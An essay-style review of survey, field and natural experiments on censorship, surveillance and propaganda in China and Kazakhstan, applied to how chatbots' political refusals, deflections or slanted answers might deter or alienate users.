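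That last result seems at odds with Huang's earlier experiment, which used the same code word and found a drop. The researchers argue that two effects cancelled out. Expecting fewer people to march made participants less keen to march themselves, while some of the material, such as the article about Xi's book, also made them keener for other reasons. This explanation depends on a statistical decomposition, and participants gave their own answer before guessing other people's, so some may have based their guess on their own answer. The effect disappeared when the researchers reversed the order of the two answers in their model, which is some evidence against this, but an unmeasured trait could still influence both.

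Xu's *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* reports a much larger shift in expectations. In March 2019, Xu gave paper questionnaires to 539 students at two universities in north and west China. The participants read about an invented dispute in which a university moves students from a new dormitory to a bad old one and won't refund the difference in price. The students in the scenario are discussing a complaint to the Ministry of Education, which is more likely to succeed if more people join, but those who join risk interrogation and a demerit on their record. Some participants then read that the university used informers, and others that it monitored students digitally. The control group read that the university did not know who was taking part. Xu's main results come from 353 participants who answered the questions both before and after reading this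 information about the university.

On average, students expected about 44 per cent of their residence hall to join the complaint. Informers lowered that figure by 18 percentage points and digital monitoring by 16. Digital monitoring also lowered students' own willingness to file a complaint by 0.28 points on a four-point scale, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The fall under informers was too small to distinguish from zero in the main analysis, perhaps because students would file the complaint online, where friends and room-mates wouldn't see it.

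Informers damaged the university's standing more than digital monitoring did. They lowered approval of how it handled student affairs by 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and trust in fellow students by about the same amount. Digital monitoring lowered trust by 0.6 points and had no clear effect on approval. Huang found that crude propaganda, by contrast, deterred people but somewhat worsened their opinion of the regime. A government could conclude from Xu's results that it can deter people and lose little goodwill, as long as no human appears to be watching.

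These effects are probably larger than a mention of surveillance would produce on an ordinary campus, because the control group was promised anonymity, which real students rarely get. The 16-point drop is also less reliable than it looks. Xu checked the before-and-after design against 186 students who answered only once, and in the digital monitoring condition the two sets of students differed significantly in how many others they expected to join.

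### A reminder that the government can look

*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa 2026) reports an online survey of 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, conducted in November 2023. One group first read that the government might be able to access information about their online activity, another read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and the control group read only standard instructions. The survey then asked whether protesting for political change, helping Russia avoid Western sanctions, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine were each justified. Respondents could choose "prefer not to answer".

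The reminder of surveillance raised the share who preferred not to answer by 3.3 percentage points on average. Most of the increase came from the protest question, where the share rose from 28.6 to about 32.6 per cent. The reminder had no effect on a harmless question about working more than fifty hours a week, which suggests that it made people wary of politics and not just of the survey. The promise of encryption had no measurable effect. Karpa suggests that people may mind losing privacy more than they value gaining it, but they may just as well have disbelieved the promise. In 2019, Kazakhstan had briefly made its citizens install software that let the state decrypt their internet traffic.

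Nearly all of the effect came from people who followed at least one foreign news source. The rate at which they declined to answer rose by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 among everyone else. Karpa may be right to call them an informed elite who know when to keep quiet, but they made up about a third of the sample, and following a single Russian channel was enough to qualify. Higher education, another sign of being informed, made no significant difference. People who followed no foreign news also declined to answer more often to begin with, so their rate had less room to rise.

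In Kazakhstan, the people who normally spoke most freely reacted most strongly, which makes one of Xu's arguments doubtful. Xu reasons that students are the group most likely to protest, so anything that deters them should deter the rest of the population even more. But someone who was never going to protest, or to answer a question about protest, can't be deterred further.

### Fear in the answers

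Karpa set out to measure how fear affects survey answers. In the protest experiments, the same fear makes answers harder to interpret, because people who intend to march but won't admit it give the same answer as people who have decided to stay at home.

Displays of state power can greatly distort the support people express in surveys. In *Lying or Believing?*, Jiang and Yang (2015) studied a nationwide survey that happened to overlap with a major political purge in Shanghai in 2006. They measured expressed and actual support separately, and found that expressed support rose dramatically after the purge. A researcher with only the expressed answers might have concluded that purges make governments popular.

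A regime that wants people to keep quiet benefits whether they have lost the nerve to protest or are only hiding their plans in the survey, but the difference matters a good deal for predicting whether a crowd will turn up. All of these experiments also measured what people said within minutes of a single treatment, and saying "yes" to a hypothetical march doesn't commit anyone to joining a real one.

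Research on real events in China, published by the Social Science Research Council, points in a similar direction. It found that both human and digital surveillance were associated with fewer protests. More human agents also made citizens' complaints less likely to turn into unrest, but more cameras did not. The agents knew their neighbourhoods and could promise unhappy residents attention as well as warn them of consequences. The residents may have resented informers, as Xu's students did, but an official who can also deal with a grievance is different from an informer who only reports on people.

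### What a refusal would need in order to deter

A chatbot's refusal to explain how to petition against the chemical plant can deter the newcomer in the way Huang's or Karpa's participants were deterred only if the newcomer sees the state behind it. The state's role is obvious in an ode to Xi Jinping or a sentence about what the government can access. Henderson's *The True Purpose of Propaganda* quotes a passage from Huang's 2015 paper suggesting that propaganda may sometimes need to be dull so that citizens "will know precisely that it is propaganda when they see it". Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, propose more generally that the public's reaction to a digital control measure depends on whether people are aware that the state intends it as control and on how intrusive it is.

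The average effect would be much smaller if few users blamed the state for a chatbot's refusal. Suppose a refusal frightens only the users who blame the state, and frightens them as much as Karpa's reminder did. If one user in five blames the state, a share chosen only for illustration, the average effect falls from 3.3 points to about 0.7, which an experiment of Karpa's size could not distinguish from zero. The true share could be far lower or higher. Even a 0.7-point effect would still be useful to a government with hundreds of millions of chatbot users.

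The newcomer would also need a reason to expect punishment. Xu's scenarios mentioned interrogation and a demerit. Karpa's reminder didn't mention punishment, but it reached people who had seen the authorities arrest thousands and kill hundreds during the unrest of January 2022, and who could infer the threat themselves. A chatbot's refusal would have to rely on similar memories.

Xu argues that people who notice deleted posts learn that someone is watching, because censors have to find a post before they can delete it. The evidence comes from a national survey that was under way when chemical explosions killed 173 people in the port of Tianjin in August 2015. Censorship on the social network Weibo rose roughly tenfold after the explosions. Compared with internet users who answered the survey in the two weeks before the explosions, those who answered in the two weeks after were less likely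 to think that the law protected their right to criticise the government and more likely to expect officials to obstruct petitions. A disaster that the government handled badly could produce both changes without censorship, but Xu replies that the effects were larger in provinces with more surveillance equipment.

The reasoning doesn't apply well to chatbots. A deleted post reveals that somebody was reading what its author may have thought was a conversation among friends. A chatbot's refusal doesn't reveal surveillance in the same way, because users already know that a machine will read their questions.

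A reply would come much closer to these treatments if it stated that the law forbids help with the request and that the service has kept a record of it. That would name the state and imply surveillance, much as Karpa's reminder did. The user would also learn that the answer was being withheld for political reasons, which could cause a backlash.

Even a frightening reply might not change what the newcomer expects of the neighbours, because a refusal in a private chat has no shared audience. Expectations about other people shifted a lot in Xu's experiment, where the whole student body faced the same monitoring, and also shifted in the 2018 experiment, where the material came from national media.

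Users' caution may not extend beyond the chatbot. Digital monitoring made the students in Xu's study less willing to complain online but barely changed their willingness to complain in front of fellow students. By analogy, a user who gets nervous about a chatbot may stop asking it about politics and talk to a friend instead. The regime would still benefit somewhat, because the friend would probably be less help in drafting a petition.

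Deflection might even have some of the same effect as deterrence without frightening anyone. A chatbot that sends the newcomer to an official complaints office offers the kind of attention that the neighbourhood agents promised. But the agents could follow up on their promise, while a chatbot that only points to the office depends on someone there handling the complaint.

The participants in these experiments encountered the treatment only once, whereas a regular chatbot user may encounter refusals every week. Chen and Zhan found that surveillance in China made people more compliant at first, but that the effect weakened as they got used to it and revised their estimate of the risk. The effect of refusals seems especially likely to weaken this way, because a user who has asked twenty forbidden questions without being punished has good evidence that asking is safe.

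An experiment could test most of this directly. When participants ask a chatbot a sensitive question, researchers could randomly give them a plain refusal, a refusal that cites the law, a connection error or a full answer, and repeat this over several weeks. They could ask participants who they thought was responsible, how strong they thought the state was and how many others they expected to join a petition. They should also record whether participants then asked the chatbot another sensitive question, since that measures behavior, not just stated intentions.

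## Survey experiments on people who learn that they are censored

Huang and Karpa reminded people of the state's power. Other researchers have told people about censorship itself, which tests for backlash more directly. *Sometimes less is more* (2019), an article about East Germany, cites laboratory experiments from the 1970s in which people who learned that they were being censored reacted with strong rejection and distrusted the censor. In more recent surveys, Chinese respondents have reacted more mildly, and in one line of research they objected less when they learned that censors also remove harmless material.

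### What a deletion suggests about the government

Wong and Liang ran an online survey experiment in China, published in the *Journal of Information Technology and Politics* in 2021. They found that awareness of censorship made respondents significantly less willing to ask the government for help when they needed it. Wong and Liang argue that people take censorship as a sign that the government can't deal with the problem it is hiding.

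Asking for less help is a quieter backlash than protest, but it could still hurt the regime, because a government that gets fewer requests learns less about what is going wrong. The result doesn't quite show that people doubted the government's competence, though, because someone who has just learned that officials suppress bad news might avoid them out of caution and would give the same answer.

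Respondents who believed that the state had censored a piece of news also found it more credible than did those who thought the sender had deleted it, so people's beliefs about who removed the news seem to matter a good deal. But respondents chose these explanations themselves, and those who already found the story believable may have been quicker to suspect the state. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference in credibility came from the belief that the state had censored the news.

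A chatbot that refuses to answer gives the user no account of events to believe. A newcomer who asks whether there were protests at a chemical plant learns no details from the refusal, but may well take it to mean that there were.

### Xiao Zhang's vanishing posts

Guo and Kostka surveyed 4,507 people in mainland China in June and July 2023 for *Knowing Is Disturbing*. Everyone read about the daily life of Xiao Zhang, a fictional character whose circumstances resembled their own. In some versions, websites and posts that Xiao Zhang used to visit became unavailable because they violated the country's regulations. In others, Xiao Zhang's own comments, posts and likes kept disappearing for the same reason. Some versions also described surveillance, which was either public, with cameras in stations and on roads, or personal, with the authorities recording Xiao Zhang's payments, journeys and chats.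 Each group read about one of the two kinds of censorship or none, and one of the two kinds of surveillance or none, which made nine groups of about 500 people.

Respondents then imagined themselves in Xiao Zhang's place and rated how much they understood, accepted, supported and were satisfied with such control, for a total score from 4 to 20. Reading that one's own posts kept disappearing lowered the score by 0.35 points on average. Reading about blocked websites lowered it by 0.18, which is not clearly different from zero. Reading about personal surveillance lowered it more, by 0.53, but that is still only about 3 points on a 100-point scale.

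The difference between the two kinds of censorship is less certain than these averages suggest. Among people who read about censorship but not surveillance, each kind lowered the score by about 0.4 points. It may therefore not matter much whether users think a chatbot's refusal is aimed at them or applies to everyone.

Guo and Kostka had expected surveillance to have the larger effect, partly because many people in China have encountered censorship, while surveillance is usually hidden. The survey also asked about the government's digital policies in respondents' own lives. Reading about Xiao Zhang's censorship barely changed those answers (by 0.02 points or less).

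Guo and Kostka offer two explanations for why people objected on Xiao Zhang's behalf but not on their own. They suspect that some respondents hid their opinions when asked about the real government, noting that answers about real life were 4.9 per cent more favourable on average. They also suggest that people rationalise the control they live under. A simpler possibility is that respondents had known for years that posts disappear, so a story about an invented person gave them no reason to change their minds about their own government.

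The emotional reactions were also milder than the word "backlash" implies. Happiness fell in all eight groups that read about some form of control. Negative feelings such as anger, fear and helplessness clearly rose only in the three groups that read about personal surveillance, although reading about blocked websites alone also raised them slightly after adjustment for respondents' backgrounds. Guo and Kostka estimate that the loss of positive feelings accounted for 40 to 80 per cent of the effect on attitudes, and the rise in negative ones for 3 to 10 per cent. These shares are less reliable than the main results because the experiment randomly assigned stories, not feelings. This pattern is still reassuring for a censor, since earlier research that Guo and Kostka cite found that anger can move people towards protest, while sadness and fear keep them away.

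Before the survey, Guo and Kostka conducted 50 interviews with 64 people in ten Chinese cities. One interviewee remembered being "furious" at first about not being able to speak, then increasingly puzzled. Another recalled feeling indignant and confused at a first blocked page and trying hard to get around it. A third thought every country has things people can't say and "you just need to follow". Anger about personal censorship seemed to fade over time. A survey that measures reactions within minutes can't detect that change, so it may overstate how much regular users still mind.

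Younger, better educated people and those who often followed foreign news were the most critical. In Kazakhstan, Karpa found that people who followed foreign news were also the ones who fell silent when reminded of surveillance. The people who are easiest to anger may therefore also be the easiest to frighten.

### When censors also remove trivia

In *Essays on Censorship and Public Opinion in Authoritarian Regimes*, Yang (2024) argues that the Chinese public may regard online censorship as a normal part of running the internet rather than as repression. In a process Yang calls normalisation, censors remove a great deal of harmless or unpopular material as well as political material, and people get used to the removals.

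PoliSciData's *Censoring the Small Stuff*, a summary of Yang's 2025 journal article, reports that of about 28 million censored social media posts, most had nothing to do with politically threatening topics. This is compatible with King and colleagues' finding that posts about collective action were among the most heavily censored, because a topic can lose nearly all its posts and still account for a small share of everything that censors delete.

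Yang then ran two survey experiments in China. Some respondents saw only examples of censored political content, while others also saw examples of censored non-political content. The second group expressed more support for both censorship and the regime. These results suggest that a government can make censorship more popular by extending it to non-political content.

People who saw the mixture objected less than people who saw only political censorship, but not necessarily less than people who saw nothing. Both groups could have become more critical than they were before the survey, with a smaller increase among those who saw the mixture. The result therefore doesn't contradict Wong and Liang, who found that awareness of censorship does some damage.

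The mixture may also have frightened people. Respondents who learn that censors remove even trivial posts might conclude that censors miss very little, and might praise the system to be safe. *Do Chinese citizens conceal opposition to the CCP in surveys* cites an analysis of 21 studies which found that people overreport their support for authoritarian regimes by 14 percentage points. If the mixture increased that tendency, the effect would look like normalisation in the data. Guo and Kostka's interviews fit normalisation better, at least for the people who described censorship as an ordinary rule, but interviewees can be cautious too.

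Broader censorship may have bothered Yang's respondents less because it changed their minds about what the whole system is for, so that they came to see a political deletion as one more breach of the rules. Some of them probably also liked the idea of a cleaner internet. They saw what had been censored, so they can't have been confused about individual posts, but people who see only a deletion notice could be. If a platform deletes only political posts, anyone who comes across a notice knows that the reason was political. If it deletes 100 political posts along with 300 gambling adverts and pieces of celebrity gossip, three notices out of four have nothing to do with politics, and a reader who can't see the missing post will usually be right to assume it was something trivial.

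The government may not have planned this normalisation, although an early abstract of Yang's article, *Normalization of Censorship*, presents it as something the government does to desensitise citizens and avoid a backlash. The 28 million posts show how wide the censorship is but not the reason for it. Officials may delete gossip simply because they dislike it.

### Noticed, attributed and ignored

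Roberts's contrast between fear and friction, and most of the formal models, assume that people who notice censorship take fright, get angry or look elsewhere for the information. With normalisation, people can instead notice a restriction, correctly attribute it to the state, and carry on as before. This suits a regime that mainly wants to withhold information, because it no longer has to hide the censorship to avoid a backlash, but it is less useful to a regime that wants to intimidate people.

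Chatbots seem well placed to produce this outcome, since they also refuse many harmless requests and users everywhere are used to it. But someone who finds a deletion notice often can't tell what the post was about, while a chatbot user always knows what the question was and may notice that the chatbot refuses only political ones. Refusing more harmless questions would make that pattern harder to notice, as in the example of the corrupt cities, but it would also make the chatbot a worse product.

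Whether people accept censorship may also depend on whether the platform admits to it. *User Experiences of Censorship in China* (Bruns, 2026) reports a conference talk by Wenqing Cheng, who held focus groups and surveyed about 780 Weibo users. Users who had received censorship notices tended to trust the platform's algorithms more, and those who trusted the algorithms supported censorship more. Users who noticed that they had been shadowbanned, meaning that the platform had hidden their posts from others without telling them, tended to have less trust.

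This suggests that covert censorship is worse for a regime than overt censorship when people discover it. But the survey measured everything at one time, so people who already trusted Weibo may have been more inclined to see its notices as fair. It also leaves out users who never noticed a shadowban, and keeping users unaware is the reason for using one. By analogy, a chatbot that openly refuses might annoy its users a little each time, while one that distorts its answers would risk more serious distrust, but only among users who noticed.

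### People who report other people's posts

Citizens also help censor each other. *Online fandom communities can facilitate state censorship, according to new research* (Lejtenyi, 2022) describes a study of a Chinese online fan community, which found that members regularly took part in censorship even when the subject wasn't political. In Yang's survey, more than half of the respondents had at some time reported online content for removal, according to PoliSciData's *How Citizen Reporting Makes Censorship Popular in China*.

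People who had reported content were also more supportive of state censorship, but people who like censorship would probably report more. Yang therefore built simulated social media pages and varied whether respondents had the opportunity and encouragement to report posts. Respondents encouraged to report ended up more supportive of the censorship apparatus, so taking part in censorship does seem to increase support for it.

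Most people presumably report things that annoy them, such as scams and insults. Once they have asked a censor for help, they may find it harder to think of censorship as something the state does to its victims. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment shows that reporting has this effect but not why.

Users have less scope for reporting in a private chat because they don't see other people's conversations, although they can complain about an answer. A nationalist who flags a chatbot's reply about Taiwan as offensive is acting much like someone who reports a post. If Yang's result carries over, flagging the reply would make that user view the restrictions more favorably, but merely receiving a refusal would not.

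### Punishment for something else

A regime can also make a visible restriction more acceptable by giving a non-political reason for it. The clearest experimental evidence concerns arrests. *Disguised Repression*, by Pan, Xu and Xu, examines cases in which a government punishes a critic for an unrelated ordinary offence, such as tax evasion. The charge is often true, since a false one could embarrass the government if disproved, but the government disguises its motive for bringing it.

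In 2022, Pan and colleagues recruited 1,065 people, mostly in Chinese cities, who read about a well-known person's online criticism of the government. One randomly chosen group read nothing about punishment. The others read that the critic had received a three-year sentence, with only the charge differing: spreading harmful information, tax evasion, or soliciting prostitutes and "group licentiousness".

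All three charges reduced support for the critic, so even the openly political one produced no backlash in this experiment. The two ordinary charges reduced support further. They also made respondents more likely to consider the arrest reasonable and less willing to express solidarity on social media. Approval of the arrest averaged 7.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Pan and colleagues report that 89 per cent believed the critic was guilty, but this counts everyone who chose 5 or more out of 10, including people who were undecided.

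Pan and colleagues argue that the ordinary charges worked by damaging the critic's moral reputation. They asked 336 respondents about the critic's morality, and those who read about an ordinary charge considered the critic less moral than did those who read about the political one. Pan and colleagues reject the explanation that the charges signalled the regime's strength, because a show of strength shouldn't make an arrest seem more reasonable. Respondents probably weren't just calling the arrest reasonable out of fear, since an openly political charge ought to frighten people at least as much, and it won less approval.

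Fear may have played some part among people who said they criticised policies online. Pan and colleagues expected those with looser moral standards to censor themselves most, because they were more likely to have done something the state could use against them. Of the 307 critics in this group, those who read about the prostitution charge were more likely to reject criticism of the government in later questions. The tax charge had no clear effect. Pan and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, which seems right because the result depends on one charge and a small part of the sample.

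They also studied nearly 13.7 million Weibo posts about 28 real critics, most of whom the authorities arrested in a 2013 crackdown. After arrests on ordinary charges, the share of posts supporting the critic fell from 40 to 28 per cent, and the share opposing the critic rose from 16 to 51 per cent. After arrests on political charges, the share supporting the critic rose from 42 to 58 per cent.

That rise is the kind of backlash the survey didn't find. Weibo users who post about an arrested critic are often already loyal followers, whereas the survey respondents had only just read about the critic. The Weibo comparison is also less controlled than the experiment. Critics arrested on ordinary charges had attracted far more attention before their arrests than those arrested on political charges, and the data omit posts that censors removed within a day. Two of the eleven supposedly ordinary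 charges were for "profiteering from spreading rumors", which is fairly close to a political charge.

The chatbot equivalent is a refusal that cites safety, missing information or a technical fault. Part of the effect should carry over, because a user who believes the excuse has no reason to resent the state. The moral part mostly shouldn't, because a refusal doesn't expose anyone as a tax evader. A refusal might still make the question look improper, since chatbots use the same words to refuse requests for help with crimes, but nobody appears to have tested this.

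The disguise also depends on trust. Pan and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which 85 per cent of the Chinese public considered the courts trustworthy. There is no comparable figure for trust in chatbots' excuses. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust* reports that 17 of 20 Chinese users interviewed strongly preferred domestic chatbots, and that one trusted a local chatbot more because "it's 'ours'". Twenty interviews are too few to show how common this feeling is, and people can like a product without believing everything it tells them.

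### Experiments with real chatbot replies

No published experiment appears to have shown people a chatbot's political refusal, deflection or slanted answer and then measured their political fear, trust in the government or self-censorship. Researchers who study chatbots' answers have to infer the effect on users. Pan and Xu, for example, wrote only that such censorship "may shape users' access to information", as Euronews (2026) quoted them. *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* cites a 2024 experiment in which Chinese chatbots made citizens more inclined to take part in public affairs online, but that experiment did not study censorship.

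The closest experiments on refusals took place in the United States and did not cover politics. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate a chatbot's replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some replies were true, some were false, and none, two or four were refusals, depending on the group.

People rated their satisfaction with an unexplained refusal at about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. They preferred false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. When the chatbot refused twice, explaining that it had found too little information or that its sources conflicted raised satisfaction to 1.9. When it refused four times, an explanation raised satisfaction only to 1.4, which was not a clear improvement, so explanations may become less effective with repetition.

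In Nahar and colleagues' study, refusals didn't change how accurate participants thought the chatbot's other answers were. If the same is true in China, users who get refusals about politics may still trust the chatbot's other answers, including distorted political ones. But the participants had no reason to suspect a political motive, and such suspicion might spread to other answers more easily than doubts about the chatbot's competence.

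*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of withholding an answer. The 480 participants read prewritten replies to requests about sensitive or possibly harmful subjects. Some replies were flat refusals. Others seemed cooperative but were deliberately vague and never admitted to holding anything back. The paper calls this partial compliance, and it is very close to deflection. The vague replies lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and similar qualities less than half as much as flat refusals did.

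Zheng and colleagues recommend vague replies to keep chatbots safe without driving users away, and a censor could use them for the same reason. Both experiments suggest that a company that must withhold an answer will please its customers more with a vague or wrong reply than with a refusal. Commercial pressure would then favour covert censorship even if the state had no preference. But the participants were Americans rating single replies, and Cheng's results hint that Chinese users may value an open notice more.

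*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) has the closest design for studying slanted answers. Some participants received a general warning before they talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their minds, and in one of the studies another group also learned the chatbot's specific motives. The researchers then measured participants' opinions on the topic and their trust in AI. These participants were warned before the conversation, whereas someone who discovers censorship through a slanted answer has usually believed the answer for a while and may feel cheated. People who trust a chatbot less after such a discovery also haven't necessarily lost trust in the government, since they may blame the company.

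## Field and natural experiments on real censorship

People don't always do what they tell a survey they would do, so some researchers have observed behaviour directly, by logging which websites people visited, counting app downloads or tracking what people wrote after a censor deleted one of their posts. These studies cover blocked websites and social media, not chatbots, but they give a better idea than surveys of whether censorship works because people fear the state or because they don't much want the censored material.

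### Free access that few students used

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) describe a field experiment that began in late 2015 with about 1,800 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing. They set aside 331 students who already had a tool for getting around the Great Firewall and randomly divided the rest. About two-thirds received a free 18-month subscription to a fast, premium tool that normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

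Chen and Yang also encouraged most of these students to read foreign news for four months. For the first two months, they used newsletters to introduce blocked news sites and explain that foreign outlets often covered sensitive events differently. For the next two months, they gave quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition. The tool logged every visit to a foreign website, so Chen and Yang didn't have to rely on students' memories.

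Free access alone changed very little. Only 55 per cent of the students given the tool without encouragement ever activated it. Chen and Yang also gave some students a free account with a Chinese video service, and 86 per cent of those activated it within a week, so the students hadn't simply overlooked the message. Students who regularly used the tool spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites. Their top sites were Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and fewer than 5 per cent of them regularly read foreign news.

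The newsletters made no difference to what students read, but the quizzes did. Among students who had activated the tool, time on the New York Times site rose to 5.6 minutes a week while the quizzes lasted, and much of the increase persisted after the payments stopped. By comparison, the newspaper's paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes a week on its website. The students also read more when there was more to learn, spending 157 per cent more time on the site than usual in the week the Panama Papers appeared. When the free subscription ran out, 23 per cent of the encouraged students paid to renew it.

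By the end, the encouraged students trusted the central government less than the others did, by 1.58 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They expected China's economy to grow by 5.9 per cent that year, while the others expected about 6.8. They were also 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but no more likely to report taking part in protests. Huang's propaganda experiment found a similar combination.

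News spread little beyond the students who read it. If a student learned about a censored event, a roommate's chance of knowing about it rose by about 13 percentage points. Chen and Yang used estimates like this to simulate giving every student free access. The share who could answer a question about the Panama Papers would rise by just 3 points. If every student also received the encouragement, the share would rise by another 30 points, to 98 per cent.

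Yang drew a practical lesson from this in an interview with the American Economic Association: "We need to tell people where to look." But the newsletters had already pointed students to the site, and that didn't work. Students seem to have needed to use the site for a while before they thought it was worth reading.

### Why low demand explains more than fear

Chen and Yang argue that the students had not looked for foreign news before because they underestimated its value. Before the experiment, students without a tool for bypassing censorship expected foreign outlets to add less to what they already knew than students with one did. The encouraged students raised their estimate after reading the New York Times and became willing to pay about a third more for access.

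Fear of punishment explains the results less well. A student who expected to be punished for reading the New York Times would be unlikely to do so for $2.50. Most students also used the tool to look at pornography at least once, even though they knew it logged their browsing. They were fairly open about politics too. When Chen and Yang asked directly, 68.9 per cent said they did not completely trust the central government, and a method that concealed individual answers gave almost the same figure, 69.7 per cent.

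Students may have kept reading for other reasons. They may have formed a habit, or visiting a banned site may be uncomfortable only the first time, and Chen and Yang accept that their experiment can't rule out either explanation. The design may also have reduced fear. Researchers gave the students a tool, described it as "professional and secure" and promised them anonymity, which is more reassurance than people get when they download an unknown app. Many of the students also came from advantaged families and may have felt safer than most people do.

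A survey of Chinese city residents in 2015 suggests that low demand isn't limited to elite students. According to Roberts's book *Censored*, only 5 per cent of those surveyed had ever got around the firewall. The others mostly said it was too much bother, they didn't know how or they had no reason to, and few mentioned fear. These answers are consistent with what the students in Beijing did, though frightened people might not admit to fear in a survey.

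All of this evidence is about reading, and fear may still stop people from passing on what they read. Chen and Yang suggest this as one reason so little news reached roommates. Fear may also explain why the encouraged students planned to emigrate rather than protest. A regime could therefore rely on indifference to keep most people from learning about a scandal, and on fear to stop the few who do from acting.

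### The Instagram block

Demand can rise suddenly if the government takes away something people already use. On 29 September 2014, three days after mass protests began in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram without warning. Roberts and a co-author then tracked posts tagged with locations in mainland China, which people could send only through a virtual private network (VPN).

The block reduced the use of Instagram in China. The number of people in the sample who posted each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. But 53 per cent carried on, even though very few people in the country had ever used a VPN. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth place in the iPhone download rankings overnight. People in China also opened new accounts on Twitter, which the firewall had blocked since 2009, at more than seven times the usual rate that day.

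These newcomers weren't dissidents. Nearly 80 per cent of the accounts they first followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. They initially wrote less about Hong Kong politics than established users in China did, but by their second day on the site they mentioned it about as often. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also jumped, including pages about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and China's leaders, which long-standing VPN users had presumably read years before. The Wikipedia counts are worldwide, so some of these readers may have lived outside China. *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, from Stanford's APARC, describes the same progression from pictures of pop stars to banned political material.

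Twitter use on the mainland didn't rise noticeably during the first two days of the Hong Kong protests, and when it did jump, there was no similar jump in Hong Kong. This suggests that the block, and not just the protests, drew people to Twitter.

Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. Unlike backlash, it doesn't require people to be angry about censorship or curious about what the government is hiding. Instagram users wanted their photos back, and the app that restored them also opened other blocked sites. They didn't need to know who had blocked Instagram. A regime that disguises its role in a restriction may avoid blame, but it can still lead people to bypass the firewall if they notice that something they value is gone.

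This is hard to reconcile with the behavior of Chen and Yang's students, who had the same kind of tool but used it for entertainment and showed almost no interest in foreign news. The difference may be partly because Chen and Yang couldn't see what students read on Twitter or Facebook, which encrypt their traffic. The Instagram users also got past the firewall during a political crisis, when there was something obvious to look up. And the block affected so many people that even a small politically curious minority would show up in the data. Among the Twitter users who discussed Liu Xiaobo's death in 2017, about three times as many had joined in the week after the block as would be expected from normal sign-ups. But roughly six times the usual number of people had joined that week, so on average they were less political than other new users.

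A gateway effect is most likely when the block is sudden, people have no good substitute for what they lost, and the state rarely punishes evasion. China slowed Google's services for years before blocking them completely in 2014. The slowdown pushed users towards Chinese providers and met few of these conditions. The Open Technology Fund, which supports tools for evading censorship, stresses that Instagram's users could have installed a VPN at any time but did so only when they lost a site they were used to.

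Emergencies can also lead people to evade censorship, even without a new block. VPN downloads spiked after the 2015 Tianjin explosions, when people were desperate for news. Chang, Hobbs and Roberts (2022) found in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* that the pandemic also led more people to bypass the firewall.

The gains may not last if the government responds. VPN users in China began to report more trouble connecting in November 2014, and by January the authorities had reportedly upgraded the firewall. Nobody outside the government knows whether the Instagram users prompted this, but several million more people getting past the firewall would have been a reason to strengthen it.

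### Bloggers who lost a post

In *Censored*, Roberts compared pairs of similar social media users who had written similar posts, where censors had removed one post and left the other alone. Users whose posts were removed were more likely to keep writing about the same topic and to complain about censorship. If censorship works through fear, they should have become more careful, especially since having one's own post deleted is more personal than losing Instagram along with everyone else.

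This comparison depends on the quality of the matching. Censors may have noticed something in the deleted posts that the matching missed, such as a more defiant tone, and defiant authors would probably have kept writing anyway. A separate experiment on readers avoids this problem. Participants who ran into a simulated block page while trying to read an article were more likely to keep reading about its topic, and were afterwards less likely to express support for internet regulation.

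Neither result means that people in China can't be frightened. Most people whose posts are deleted suffer no further punishment, and they may well have learned this from experience. Roberts reports that the government mainly threatens journalists, activists and others with a large audience.

Deletion can still shorten online discussion, even when it annoys the author. Fewer censors work at weekends, so sensitive posts stay up for longer. Roberts used this to study online discussion of 120 self-immolations in protest at Chinese rule in Tibet between 2011 and 2013. People discussed the self-immolations for longer when they took place at a weekend. The more likely explanation is that quick deletion cuts conversations short, although people may just have more time to talk at weekends.

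When a chatbot refuses a question, the user is in a similar position to someone whose post was deleted, except that the refusal hides nothing from other readers. If people react to refusals as they did to the block page, they will rephrase the question or look elsewhere. The regime would then have annoyed them without cutting short any public discussion, although it would still have withheld the answer.

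### What the censors delete

If deletions annoy people, a regime has good reason to save them for posts that could do real damage. King and colleagues found roughly this pattern in 2011. Censors removed about 13 per cent of the posts in their data overall, but the share was far higher when online discussion surged around events with collective-action potential. In three such cases that they examined closely, including protests in Inner Mongolia and the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, it was about 80 per cent, whether the posts supported or criticised the state. For sensitive subjects without such potential, including the one-child policy and rising food prices, it was about 10 per cent, again regardless of the post's position.

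Some individual decisions look very odd if the aim is to protect the government's reputation. Censors left up a tirade against the government of Yulin, which the author called "shameless with greed". They deleted a post that condemned a man for setting off bombs in Fuzhou over housing demolition and praised the government's compensation for people who lost their homes. Pornography and criticism of the censors themselves were the two exceptions to the general pattern, and censors removed both at a high rate all the time.

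This first study could include only posts that had appeared online, however briefly. Many Chinese sites hold posts for review before publication, so the researchers would have missed any criticism that censors stopped at this stage. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) therefore opened accounts on 100 social media sites and, in three rounds between April and July 2013, submitted 1,200 posts that their team had written by hand.

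Some posts were about current events with collective-action potential, such as a village protest over farmland that officials had taken for a golf course. Others were about events such as a new corruption policy or a stock market crash. For each event, the team wrote posts for and against the government, using the same keywords in both. Each account submitted one post about a collective-action event and one about another kind of event. The researchers chose at random which of the two supported the government and which criticised it. They then checked from computers around the world which posts appeared and which later disappeared.

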